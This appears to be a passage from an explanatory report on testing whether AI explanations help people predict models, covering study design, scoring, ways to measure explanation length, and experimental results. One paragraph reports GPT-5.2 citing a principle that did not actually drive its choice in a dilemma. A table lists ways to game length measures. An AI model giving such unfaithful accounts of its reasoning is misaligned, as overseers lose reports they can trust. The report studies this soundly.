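Researchers measure simulatability by comparing readers' predictions with what the target model does. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) traces the idea to papers from 2016 and 2019 and to an explainable-AI programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency. The predictions are easy to score, but the test is harder to design because people can predict a model well for reasons unrelated to the explanation.

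### Designing the test

To test whether explanations help its loan officers predict its model, the bank would first have to choose which applications to show them. If the model is usually right about who will repay, an experienced officer can predict most of its decisions by judging the applicants, without knowing anything about the model. Hase and Bansal prevented this by drawing equal numbers of inputs from four groups: the model's correct and incorrect "yes" answers, and its correct and incorrect "no" answers. With this mix, someone who always knows the right answer matches the model only half the time.

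Balancing also changes what the score means. Hase and Bansal's income classifier was right about 83% of the time, so its mistakes made up about a sixth of ordinary cases but half of the test. Each mistake therefore counted about five times as much as one of the model's correct answers. A reader's accuracy on the balanced set could be quite different from her accuracy on ordinary cases.

Another solution is to use a task about which participants have no intuitions. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated random wavy curves, hid a peak or a valley in each, and presented the sorting of the curves into two classes as the work of an AI.

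In the learning phase that follows, readers see examples of inputs with the model's outputs. People learn a lot from examples alone, so the study needs a baseline without explanations. Hase and Bansal's students correctly predicted the income model's output about 71% of the time before they saw any explanations, and about 82% of the time with explanations from the best method. Those explanations therefore added about 11 percentage points. Without the baseline, comparing the students with random guessing (50%) would have put the gain at 32 points.

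Hase and Bansal tested the same people twice on the same inputs, first without explanations and then with them. This cancels out differences between people, but they may do better the second time even if the explanations don't help. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) criticised the design for this reason and assigned a separate group to each condition. Separate groups have to be larger because people's accuracy varies so much. Among the participants who received the best explanations in Baer and colleagues' study, accuracy had a standard deviation of 24 points, so the average of 30 such people would have a standard error of about 4 points.

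An explanation might also help just by making people pay attention. To check this, Colin and colleagues showed one group heatmaps that marked the visually striking parts of each image and had nothing to do with the model. Explanations in words may also contain useful information about the task but little about the model. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave an AI judge one model's step-by-step reasoning and asked it to predict a different model's answers. Reasoning from a Llama model raised the judge's share of exact matches by 24 points when the judge predicted Llama's answers, and by an average of 18 points when it predicted other models' answers. So any competent model's reasoning about the same passage would have produced much of the gain.

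The researchers must then decide whether readers can see explanations during the test. LIME, a common method, lists the features that pushed a prediction up or down. Hase and Bansal's version also included the predicted output, so anyone who saw the explanation for a test input could read off the answer. They therefore showed people explanations for one set of inputs and tested forward simulation on another, as Colin and colleagues did with images. In counterfactual simulation, the explanation can stay visible because it covers the original input, while readers predict the output for an altered one. Baer and colleagues also left their heatmaps visible, because a heatmap showed where to look on the curve but not whether the feature there was a peak or a valley.

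If explanations are withheld during the test, it partly measures memory. Hase and Bansal's students could not look back at the examples, and some had trouble remembering what they had learned. Colin and colleagues let people consult the training examples during the test. The better choice depends on how people will use the explanations. An officer can look things up in a manual at her desk, but may have to rely on memory when talking to an applicant.

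Participants need clear instructions to predict the model's answer rather than the correct one. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, told participants to guess what "the robot" would answer even if they thought that answer was wrong. They also required a guess on every question. If people can skip questions, an explanation that applies to very few inputs may get an excellent score on the few that remain. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) instead has people judge whether the explanation implies an answer to the altered question, and leaves questions for which it implies none out of the score. The score therefore measures whether an explanation is right where it applies, but not how often it applies.

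The last step is to compute the gain, and researchers do this in at least three ways. Hase and Bansal subtract the baseline accuracy from the accuracy with explanations. Colin and colleagues divide the second by the first. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the difference by the largest improvement possible:

$$\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

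The choice can reverse a ranking, as two invented results show:

| | Without explanations | With explanations | Difference | Ratio | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 60% | 75% | 15 points | 1.25 | 37.5% |
| Method B | 80% | 90% | 10 points | 1.125 | 50% |

The third formula assumes that perfect prediction is possible, but *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different outputs for the same input. If a model gives its usual answer nine times out of ten, no reader can predict its answers with more than 90% accuracy, so method B has achieved all the improvement possible.

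### Choosing a measure of error

The human studies described below all score accuracy, which counts every error the same. Accuracy is easy to understand, but it isn't proportional to the information in the predictions. Suppose the model gives each of two answers half the time, and the reader's errors are equally common in both directions. If her error rate is e, each prediction carries 1 − H(e) bits about the model's decision. As in the bank example, this is 0.189 bits at 75% accuracy and 0.531 at 90%. At 60% accuracy, it is 0.029. Going from 60% to 75% multiplies the information by more than six, and going from 75% to 90% adds about twice as many bits as the first increase did.

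The reader gets some of these bits from the application itself, so only the increase over the baseline is due to the explanation. The formula also gives 0.189 bits to a reader who is *wrong* 75% of the time, because anyone who knew this could reverse her answers. The formula can therefore supplement accuracy but not replace it.

With *log loss*, the reader gives a probability instead of a yes or no. Her score for each case is $-\log_2 q$, where q is the probability she gave to what the model did, and lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 1 bit per case. A reader who is right 75% of the time and always gives her prediction a probability of 75% averages 0.811 bits, an improvement of 0.189, which matches the figure above. If she is equally accurate but gives her predictions a probability of 95%, she averages 1.14 bits, which is worse than always answering 50%. Log loss therefore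 penalises an explanation that makes people overconfident, whereas accuracy does not.

Predictions on a scale raise a similar issue. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), people wrote instructions for a chatbot and predicted how strongly it would show traits such as empathy. Their predictions for empathy correlated fairly well (0.68) with a measurement taken inside the model. But people also overestimated traits, with effect sizes from 0.74 to 1.19 standard deviations, which the correlation alone would not have shown.

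Some errors may also do more harm than others. If an officer wrongly predicts approval, the applicant may pay a fee and get a refusal on her credit record. If the officer wrongly predicts refusal, the applicant might only waste a week looking elsewhere. Suppose the bank scores the first kind of error as 5 and the second as 1. An officer who makes four errors of the first kind then scores 20, while one who makes ten of the second kind scores 10. The second officer is the better predictor for this purpose, despite being less accurate.

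A worst-case measure makes little sense for single yes/no predictions, since anyone who makes one mistake gets the worst possible score. It is more useful to report the lowest accuracy for any group of cases, such as self-employed applicants or recent immigrants. But small groups give noisy estimates, and the lowest of many noisy estimates will look bad even when the reader predicts all groups equally well.

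### Results with human readers

Hase and Bansal's 2020 study collected 2,166 predictions in 39 test sessions. It covered LIME, three other methods, and a composite of all four. Anchor gives a rule that nearly guarantees the prediction, a prototype method shows the most similar known case, and a decision-boundary method shows step by step how to edit the input until the output flips. The target models classified film reviews as positive or negative and predicted from census records whether people earned more than $50,000. The table shows the change in students' accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw explanations. The last two columns regroup the same predictions by type of test.

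| Method | Film reviews | Income records | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these changes were statistically significant: LIME on income records and prototypes in counterfactual simulation. With 20 comparisons at the 5% level, chance alone would produce about one significant result, so the evidence for either effect is modest.

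In one failure, the model rated a review that began "A bittersweet film" as positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for that rating. The altered review had "teary" instead, so the rule no longer applied and readers could not tell from it what the model would do. Students made 13 predictions for this review after seeing explanations from the various methods, and only 7 were correct.

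Colin and colleagues ran a larger study, recruiting 1,150 people online and analysing about 720 who passed their checks, with roughly 30 in each condition. In each of three rounds, participants saw five images with the model's outputs, then predicted its output for seven new ones. The explanations were *attribution maps*, heatmaps of the parts of an image that most influenced the model. The first target model told huskies from wolves using the background, the second sorted leaves into two botanical families, and the third confused two species of fox. The scores are accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who saw no explanations, averaged over the three rounds.

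| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM, the best method for the huskies, raised accuracy in the last round from 63% to 84%. No method helped on the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows which part of an image the model relies on, but not what about that part matters. When the background gives the answer away, the location is enough because people notice the snow. With two kinds of fox, a heatmap may highlight the ears in every image, and people still have to guess what about the ears matters. To test this idea, the researchers used the image metric LPIPS to compare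 the highlighted regions of the two classes. The heatmaps helped less when those regions looked more alike. With only three tasks, this evidence is suggestive at best, but the idea would explain why even a correct heatmap can fail to help.

They also checked a standard automatic test of faithfulness, which deletes the pixels that a heatmap marks as important and measures how far the model's score drops. Heatmaps that did well on this test were no more useful to people than other heatmaps, and possibly less useful.

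The methods in that comparison produced heatmaps that also differed in appearance, so in 2026 Baer and colleagues tested the effect of correctness alone. They showed 200 people the same style of heatmap, shifted so that 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted area covered the peak or valley that determined the class. Average accuracy was 69%, 62.5%, 54% and 52.5% respectively, where guessing would give 50%. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right, while many others did no better than chance. With heatmaps that were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. Even so, 40% of those whose heatmaps were 70% correct agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Every group saw heatmaps, so the study can't show whether a bad heatmap is worse than none.

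Recent research has moved on to language models, which can explain their own answers in words. Hong and Roth's study with people used yes/no questions that GPT-4 had answered, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car. For each question, 28 volunteers saw GPT-4's answer and predicted its answer to an altered version, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. Language models wrote some of the altered questions freely. The rest followed set patterns based on theories of conversation: swapping a key term ("a sports car" for "a car"), changing "all" to "some", adding background facts, or denying something the original question took for granted.

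Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. The standard error of each accuracy is nearly 2 points, and the condition with explanations always came second, so the gain is hard to distinguish from no effect. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. Log loss can't be calculated because the volunteers didn't give probabilities, but it would penalize such a large rise in confidence with almost no rise in accuracy.

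The results also varied widely by type of question. Accuracy with explanations was 84% when a word like "all" had changed, but only 40% when the new question negated an assumption, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. Volunteers' comments suggest that explanations helped when they gave a criterion people could apply to the new question, but not when the question changed a condition the explanation never mentioned. The comments also suggest that a persuasive but irrelevant detail sometimes led people to abandon a correct guess.

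Hong and Roth ran the same test with two AI judges and found much larger gains, averaging about 30 points for the weaker judge and 15 for the stronger. But the judges could decline to answer, and each refusal counted as an error. In one typical condition, explanations raised the share of questions that the weaker judge attempted from 57% to 91%, and its overall accuracy from 48% to 81%. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 84% to 88%. Most of the gain came from answering more often, which the volunteers could not do because they had to answer every question.

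Explanations can also consist of well-chosen examples. *INSIGHTS* (Eini Porat, Gutman and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for picking stretches of a time series that are both important and varied, so that people can see how a forecasting model behaves without going through all the data. In a test, 103 participants each saw six example forecasts from a very simple model of share prices, which predicted that each price would equal the last one plus some noise. For each of four new price charts, they then picked the model's forecast from three options. Participants were right 77% of the time with examples chosen by INSIGHTS, compared with 68% with examples chosen by an older method, ProtoDash (p = 0.08).

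Both groups did much better than the 33% expected from guessing. But someone who had never seen the model might also beat 33% by choosing the most sensible-looking forecast, so that figure is not a no-explanation baseline. The study is more useful as a comparison of two encoders. Both groups saw six examples, so the messages were about the same length, and a difference in accuracy would mean that one method made better use of the space. A nine-point improvement would be useful, but this difference could be due to chance.

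Few studies control length in this way. Colin and colleagues argue against simplifying some methods' explanations to make them easier for participants, because complexity is part of what a method produces. Leaving the explanations as they are is reasonable for choosing between finished methods, but it gives only one point on each method's curve of prediction accuracy against length.

### Prediction and mechanism

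An obvious objection to all these tests is that someone can predict what a model will do without knowing why it does it. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) quotes an example from the philosopher Carl Craver. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers when slid against each other, and people can multiply too, but most use a different method. Someone who thought people multiplied by sliding sticks could still predict their answers perfectly.

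Baer and colleagues found something similar in people. After the test, they asked participants what pattern the AI used. Of the 23 people who saw correct heatmaps and predicted at least 80% of the classes, only 12 described the peaks and valleys. The other 11 did not give the reason for the decisions they predicted. Nine described something else, such as the overall trend, and two reported no pattern. Some of them may have known the pattern but been unable to put it into words, which is hard with abstract curves.

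An explanation can also be accurate without helping people predict the model, and a complete copy of the model is only the extreme case. The heatmaps in Baer and colleagues' best condition correctly marked the part of the curve that mattered, yet 28 of 51 people fell short of 80%. By this test, an explanation that doesn't improve predictions has failed, however true it is. An engineer who wants to repair the model may disagree, because a correct account of one faulty component could be what she needs even if it doesn't help her predict most outputs.

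Counterfactual simulation answers part of the objection. In the earlier example, the bank's refusal letters cite debts, but its model decides by postcode. Suppose that most applicants from the refused postcodes do have high debts. Readers who believe the false explanation can then predict decisions on ordinary applications nearly as well as readers who know the true one. But if a refused applicant's debts are lowered and her postcode stays the same, readers who believe the false explanation will expect approval, and the model will still refuse her. Saying that debts caused the refusal partly means that different debts would have led to a different decision, and the altered application tests this directly. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) uses Doshi-Velez and Kim's original version of the task, which goes a little further because readers have to find the edit themselves.

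Mayne and colleagues found a real case of this kind. They gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The principle fitted the first answer perfectly, and only the altered dilemma showed that it was not what determined the choice. (The readers in this study were language models, and explanations did help them overall, giving between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement across 18 target models.)

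The quality of the test depends on how the inputs are altered. Mayne and colleagues argue that changing only one thing at a time can miss how factors interact, while inserting random words or making free edits can produce nonsense. Hase and Bansal's altered reviews included the unnatural phrase "vibrant with devoid events", but they defend such inputs because the model will still respond to them in some way. If an alteration goes too far, the reader needs knowledge that the explanation doesn't contain. Mayne and colleagues take an example from earlier work in which a model explains that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea, and the reader must then predict whether the model will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. In their own test, Mayne and colleagues used real records that differ from the original in at most two features. This keeps the cases realistic but leaves out combinations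 that never occur in the data, which may be the only way to distinguish between two causes that normally occur together.

Some claims about how a model works can be tested without human readers. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, studied image classifiers that attribute their decisions to parts of an object, such as a bird's wing. If the wing supplied the evidence, painting over it should remove that evidence. In one example, an existing classifier still attributed 99% of the part's original contribution to it after it was painted over, so that contribution must have come from elsewhere in the image. The researchers built a classifier that processes each part separately, and its explanations predicted the effect of removing a part with a rank correlation of 0.94, compared with at most 0.34 for the other methods. This confirms which parts the classifier used,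 but it doesn't show whether the explanations help people predict the classifier.

Altered inputs cannot distinguish two mechanisms that give the same output for every possible input, as the sticks and the person do for multiplication. According to *Simulating is not always understanding* (2026), a paper about computer models of cells, understanding a mechanism includes being able to predict what happens when its components change. Rubbing the markings off the sticks stops them from multiplying but does not affect the person. Researchers can similarly switch off a component of a neural network and ask readers to predict what the network will do. The score would still be the error in people's predictions, but the source would include the behaviour of altered models as well as the model's behaviour on altered inputs.

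## Counting the length of an explanation

Plotting error against length requires a way to measure length. Explanations have no natural unit of length, unlike compressed video, which engineers measure in bits. Researchers can count words, bits, rules or seconds of reading, and the choice can change which of two explanations is shorter.

### Words, tokens and bits

Words are easy to count, but a word count counts "the" and "amortisation" the same. Language models work with *tokens*, which are common words or pieces of words. A token count has the same weakness, and it also depends on how each model splits up text.

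Counting bits allows for how predictable the text is. A language model reads the text so far and gives a probability to every possible next token. The *code length* of the token that does come next is −log₂ of its probability, and the length of the whole text is the sum:

$$L=-\sum_i \log_2 P(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

If the model gives "income" a probability of one half after "whose debts exceed half their", encoding the word takes 1 bit. A word with a probability of one in a thousand takes about 10 bits.

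Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, applied this measure to web pages, encyclopaedia articles and poems. The average code length can never fall below the true entropy of the text, but a better predictor brings it closer, so anyone reporting a count in bits has to name the model used. Three of the four models in the study agreed almost perfectly when given more than 1,000 characters of context but differed a good deal with fewer than 100, which is a problem for measuring explanations that are only a sentence long.

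The method goes back to a guessing game that Shannon described in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* in 1951. A person guesses the next letter of an unfamiliar text, and keeps guessing until they get it right. In one run of 102 letters and spaces, the first guess was right 79 times. An identical twin who made the same guesses could rebuild the whole text from a list of how many guesses each letter took. That list is mostly 1s, so it compresses well. Shannon used such results to estimate that the entropy of English is between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter when the reader knows the previous 100 letters. It would be about 4.8 bits if all 26 letters and the space were equally likely.

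Later estimates mostly fall in or near that range. *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) lists 1.25 to 1.35 bits per character from a gambling version of the game, 1.46 from data compression and 1.77 from a method based on finding repeated strings. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) used a large language model to estimate about 3.7 bits per token for 925 Reddit stories, or 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character at three to four characters per token.

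So 1 bit per character is a fair round number for English, though the actual figure varies. Scheibner and colleagues found that code lengths were still falling slowly with 10,000 characters of context, and that poems took more bits per character than web pages. Sources disagree about technical prose. Shannon reported that people guess scientific writing somewhat less well than ordinary literary English. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), which counts the bits in technical descriptions, says that academic and technical writing usually has much lower entropy. Both may be right, since specialists can predict phrases that other readers can't.

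### The bits in a page

A 500-word page has about 3,000 characters, at five letters and a space per word. At 1 bit each, that makes 3,000 bits. Other assumptions give quite different totals:

| Assumption | Bits in the page |
|---|---|
| Every token in a 150,000-token vocabulary is equally likely | 10,800 |
| 1.77 bits per character | 5,300 |
| 10 bits per word | 5,000 |
| 1.3 bits per character (Shannon's upper bound) | 3,900 |
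| 1 bit per character | 3,000 |
| 0.6 bits per character (Shannon's lower bound) | 1,800 |

The top row is an upper limit. A token from a vocabulary of 150,000 can carry up to log₂ 150,000, or 17.2 bits, and the page has about 630 tokens if each covers 4.8 characters, the average for one of Scheibner and colleagues' models on web text. But a page that used all 17.2 bits per token would be a random string of tokens. Of the roughly 2^10,800 strings of that length, only about 2^3,000 read like ordinary English.

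The gap between ceiling and content can be much wider. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (Guo and Guo, 2026) studies how AI agents keep track of who may use which computer service. It uses the same kind of ceiling: a memory of B tokens from a vocabulary of V can hold at most (B+1) log₂ V bits. In the formats tested, one item of the record took about 20 tokens to write out for a language model. Some items are yes/no facts, such as whether a user belongs to a group. Such an item carries at most one bit, although 20 tokens could carry over 300.

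Even the 3,000 bits are only an upper limit on what the page can convey about the target model, because some of them encode the choice of wording. A writer who chooses at random between "refuse", "reject" and "turn down" adds 1.6 bits to the text without telling the reader anything more about the bank's decisions.

The 10 bits per word in the table come from *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, which offers that rate as an alternative to 1 bit per character. It takes about 10 bits to pick one word from the 875 of Simplified Technical English, a restricted form of English for maintenance manuals, if all are equally likely. The choice of rate can change which of two explanations counts as shorter. An explanation of ten long words that fill 100 characters is 100 bits long at either rate. One of fourteen short words that fill 70 characters is 70 bits long at the character rate and 140 at the word rate.

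Length in bits under a language model can differ even more sharply from length in words. Repeating the same paragraph ten times in an explanation multiplies the word count by ten but adds very few bits, because a good model predicts the copies almost perfectly.

### Rules, seconds and effort

When an explanation is a set of rules, researchers often count the rules, the terms in each rule or the features mentioned. This assumes that every rule is about equally hard to use. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested which kinds of complexity slow people down. They invented rules for what different aliens like to eat, or which medicines suit them, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people online and analysed responses from the 367 who passed a practice round and didn't take long breaks.

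Each extra rule added about 1 second to the time people took to answer correctly, each extra term in the rules' conclusions about 2 seconds, and each newly defined concept about 6 seconds. So replacing six rules with three new concepts would shorten the explanation but make each answer about 12 seconds slower. This estimate is rough, because people could skip rules that didn't apply but had to use every concept to answer the questions about concepts.

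People also took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a concept had a name and its own definition than when its conditions were written out wherever they applied. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that separate definitions may make the rules harder to scan.

None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed, and people seem to have coped with harder explanations by taking longer. A study that measured only accuracy would have missed this slowdown.

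The time a reader spends on an explanation reflects the effort it takes more closely than a word count does, but that time also depends on the task and the reader. In the experiment that varied the number of rules, counterfactual questions took 14 to 21 seconds longer than forward simulation. Brysbaert and Vantieghem (2023), in *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate*, timed 94 Dutch speakers on short texts and found silent reading speeds from 129 to 878 words a minute. At those speeds, a 500-word page would take the slowest reader nearly four minutes and the fastest 34 seconds.

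Researchers can also ask people how much effort an explanation took, as Sanneman and colleagues' use of mental workload suggests. Lage and colleagues' participants rated each explanation from 1 (very easy to use) to 5 (very hard), and the ratings mostly followed the same pattern as response times. This may be partly because online workers who finish sooner earn more per hour. Ratings can capture strain that response times miss, but researchers can't compute them from the text, and they don't necessarily reflect how well people predict the model.

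### How to make an explanation look short

Here are three ways to explain the bank's model to a loan officer:

- "Refuse anyone whose debts exceed half their income." (8 words)
- "Refuse if DTI > 0.5." (5 words, counting the symbol as one)
- "Apply section 12 of the lending manual." (7 words)

All three versions count as one rule, even though the third may stand for twenty pages of rules. The second uses DTI, which stands for the ratio of debt to income. An officer who uses the abbreviation every day will find this version as clear as the first, but it is useless to a reader who doesn't know what DTI means.

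Anyone rewarded for short explanations could exploit these differences, much as video engineers exploited VMAF:

| Measure | What it counts | How to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Words or tokens | The amount of text | Use dense jargon and private abbreviations |
| Bits under a language model | How hard the text is to predict | Refer in ordinary phrases to a long document, or give the model the definitions beforehand |
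| Rules, terms or features | The number of parts | Join several rules with "or", or use a feature that takes a complicated formula to compute |
| Reading time | Seconds until the reader moves on | Write something that people skim or give up on |
| Reported workload | How hard the task felt | Leave out the difficult cases |

Measuring length with a language model makes private abbreviations count as long, because the model can't easily predict them. It doesn't stop an explanation from looking short by referring to "the lending manual", because that phrase is ordinary English.

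Testing readers' predictions will expose some of these tricks, because people make more errors if they skim the text or never learn about the difficult cases. But the test won't expose a reference to the manual if readers have already studied the manual, or if they can look things up and nobody times them. The count should therefore include whatever readers have to consult to make their predictions.

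### What people can take in

If a page holds about 3,000 bits, it is tempting to divide by some human speed limit and work out how long a reader needs. Published figures for human intake measure different things, however:

| Activity | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Silent reading | About 240 words a minute | Words read at a normal pace |
| Speech in 17 languages | 39 bits per second | Syllables, scored by how hard each is to predict from the one before |
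| Listening to a talk in English | 13 bits per second | Characters, at 1 bit each |
| Expert typing in English | 10 bits per second | Characters, at 1 bit each |
| Memorising binary digits | 5 bits per second | Digits recalled correctly afterwards |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 18 bits per second | The order of the pack, recalled after five minutes |
| Working memory | About 4 to 7 chunks | Familiar units held in mind at once |

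The reading speed of 240 words a minute is an average that Brysbaert and Vantieghem take from earlier research, which had lowered it from the traditional 300. Their own participants averaged 252. Speed also depends on the purpose of reading, and *The Myth of Normal Reading* cites averages of about 212, 250 and 300 words a minute on three standard tests. At 240 words a minute, a 500-word page takes just over two minutes, or 24 bits per second. This rate doesn't measure how much the reader could use afterwards.

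The speech figure comes from recordings of people reading short texts aloud, with ten speakers for each language. *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* (CNRS, 2019) found that the languages carry between 5 and 8 bits per syllable, and those with less per syllable are spoken faster, so they all convey about 39 bits per second. But the researchers judged each syllable's predictability only from the syllable before it, while listeners also use grammar and the sense of the sentence. Shannon's letters show how much context matters, since a letter carries 3.3 bits to someone who knows only the previous letter and about 1 bit to someone who knows the previous hundred. The missing context probably explains most of the gap between the 39 bits per second for speech and the 13 for listening.

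Most of the remaining figures come from *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), which surveyed nearly a century of measurements and concluded that people operate at about 10 bits per second. It gets this rate for typing by multiplying two words a second by five characters a word and 1 bit a character. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) explains that the figure is the uncertainty about a task's outcome that a person removes each second. For typing, it depends on which keys the person presses, regardless of how hard.

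Zheng and Meister estimate that people read at 28 to 45 bits per second, well above their own round figure of 10. They calculate this from how long the eyes rest on one spot (200 to 250 milliseconds) and how many letters they take in there (seven to nine). At six characters per word, this rate implies 280 to 450 words a minute, faster than most people read. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times in 2024 that the 10-bit estimate leaves out the unconscious signals that keep people upright and walking, and that including them would raise it enormously. He found the argument convincing for conscious tasks, though.

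Dividing 3,000 bits by 10 bits per second gives five minutes, which is roughly how long an expert would need to type the page out. There is no reason to think a loan officer would need the same time to learn to predict the bank's model from it.

### Chunks

The capacity of working memory can't be converted into bits without knowing what it is holding. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller argued that people can hold about seven items in mind, and Nelson Cowan later lowered the estimate to about four. The items are *chunks*, meaning anything the person already treats as a unit. Lage and colleagues give the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are much easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA, because a reader who knows the agencies has only three items to remember instead of nine.

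A chunk has no fixed size in bits. Seven random decimal digits contain 23 bits, while seven random words from the 875 in Simplified Technical English contain 68. Someone who can hold seven of either in memory therefore holds about three times as many bits when the chunks are words.

A familiar concept counts as one unit of an explanation's length, however much it unpacks into. To an experienced officer, "self-employed with irregular income" may be a single idea that brings to mind dozens of past applicants. A newcomer has to hold the parts separately and work out what they imply. Dense jargon therefore makes an explanation shorter for the officer, but for the newcomer it only reduces the word count.

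Zhong and colleagues tried to relate chunks to bits. They had a language model divide each story into a few coherent parts, then divide those parts again, down to single words or short phrases. The sizes of the parts resembled those from splitting text at random into up to four pieces at each level. The entropy of that random splitting was about 3.6 bits per token, close to the 3.7 they had measured for the stories. They suggest that the limit of four reflects the capacity of working memory. But a language model divided the stories, not human readers, and the best-fitting limit ranged from two or three for children's stories to six for poems. The match in entropy is intriguing, but it doesn't yet provide a way to convert chunks to bits.

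### Costs paid once and costs paid every time

Learning a new term takes effort once, and after that the term makes every explanation shorter. Suppose the bank explains individual decisions to its officers. Written out in full, each explanation takes 60 words. With a 400-word glossary of defined terms, each takes 20. (These numbers are invented.)

| Number of explanations | Total words, written out | Total words, with the glossary |
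|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 420 |
| 5 | 300 | 500 |
| 10 | 600 | 600 |
| 50 | 3,000 | 1,400 |
| 200 | 12,000 | 4,400 |

The glossary is 400 words long and saves 40 words per explanation, so it starts to save words overall after ten explanations. Counting only the explanations makes the glossary look three times as efficient from the start, while counting its full length against a single explanation makes it look seven times worse.

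The number of words saved depends on how many explanations each reader gets. An officer who reads 50 of them reads 1,600 fewer words. If the bank instead sends one explanation to each of 50 applicants, each applicant has to read 420 words instead of 60.

The table also assumes that people remember the glossary. Lage and colleagues told participants that each question was about a different alien, to discourage them from carrying anything over, so the 6 seconds per concept applies to unfamiliar concepts. That time presumably falls with practice, but their experiment can't show how quickly.

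Training also adds to the length of an explanation only once. The five example images in each round of Colin and colleagues' study add a lot per prediction when spread over seven predictions, but would add very little for somebody who will work with the model for years.

When counting the length of an explanation, it is easy to overlook information that only has to be supplied once. Measuring a page in bits under a language model assumes that the writer and reader already share that model. One of the models Scheibner and colleagues used has about 8 billion parameters, or 128 billion bits at 16 bits each, and the 3,000 bits for the page include none of these. Leaving them out is reasonable because the reader already knows English. It would be less reasonable to leave out a glossary written specially for these explanations, or the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that describes a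 neural network's internal activity as a short list of features.

At the extreme, the glossary could list every decision the model has made, and each explanation would be just an entry number. Similarly, the 189-bit message for the bank's 1,000 decisions was short because the colleague already had the codebook.

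## What happens to human predictions as explanations get longer

Only experiments can show how people's prediction errors change as explanations get longer, and few experiments vary length. Most of those compare only two to five lengths. They suggest that very short explanations can be useless, that errors fall and then level off as length increases, and that too much detail can make predictions worse, though the evidence for this last effect is the weakest.

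### Extracts from film reviews

Some text classifiers select part of a text, called a *rationale*, and classify the text from that part alone, so the rationale serves as an explanation. Designers usually train them to find the shortest rationale that still gives the right answer, assuming that people find short ones easier to understand. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, tested this assumption with a classifier that lets researchers set the rationale's length. They used it to extract 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of each of 100 film reviews, and selected random words at the same lengths for comparison. Readers saw only the selected words and guessed whether the full review was positive or negative. The 110 online workers completed 1,169 assignments of five reviews each, and nobody saw the same review twice.

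At 10% length, people were right 61% of the time with the classifier's extracts and 63% of the time with random words. Each figure comes from roughly 585 judgements and has a standard error of about 2 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The significant difference that Shen and colleagues report (p = 0.02) is in which labels people chose, not in how often they were right. The safer conclusion is that the shortest extracts were no better than random words.

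People did better with longer extracts. The table gives F1 scores for the negative reviews. F1 combines the share of negative reviews that people identified with the share of their "negative" answers that were right.

| Share of the review shown | Classifier's extract | Random words |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.70 |

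Shen and colleagues conclude that the gain starts to flatten at around 40% of the text, whereas most earlier work on these reviews extracted 10% to 30%. But for positive reviews, the score still rose from 0.81 at 40% to 0.85 at 50%. Without longer extracts, it is hard to say where the score levels off.

Short extracts can fail because they lose context. If a review says a film is not life-affirming, an extract may keep "life-affirming" and drop the "not". When an extract is only a few words long, one misleading phrase makes up much of it.

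The study used only reviews that the classifier had judged correctly, so people could predict the classifier just by judging the reviews themselves. The curve therefore shows how much of a review people need to read to understand it. On reviews that the classifier got wrong, a longer extract might even make people worse at predicting the classifier, because it would make the right answer more obvious.

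### When length costs time but not accuracy

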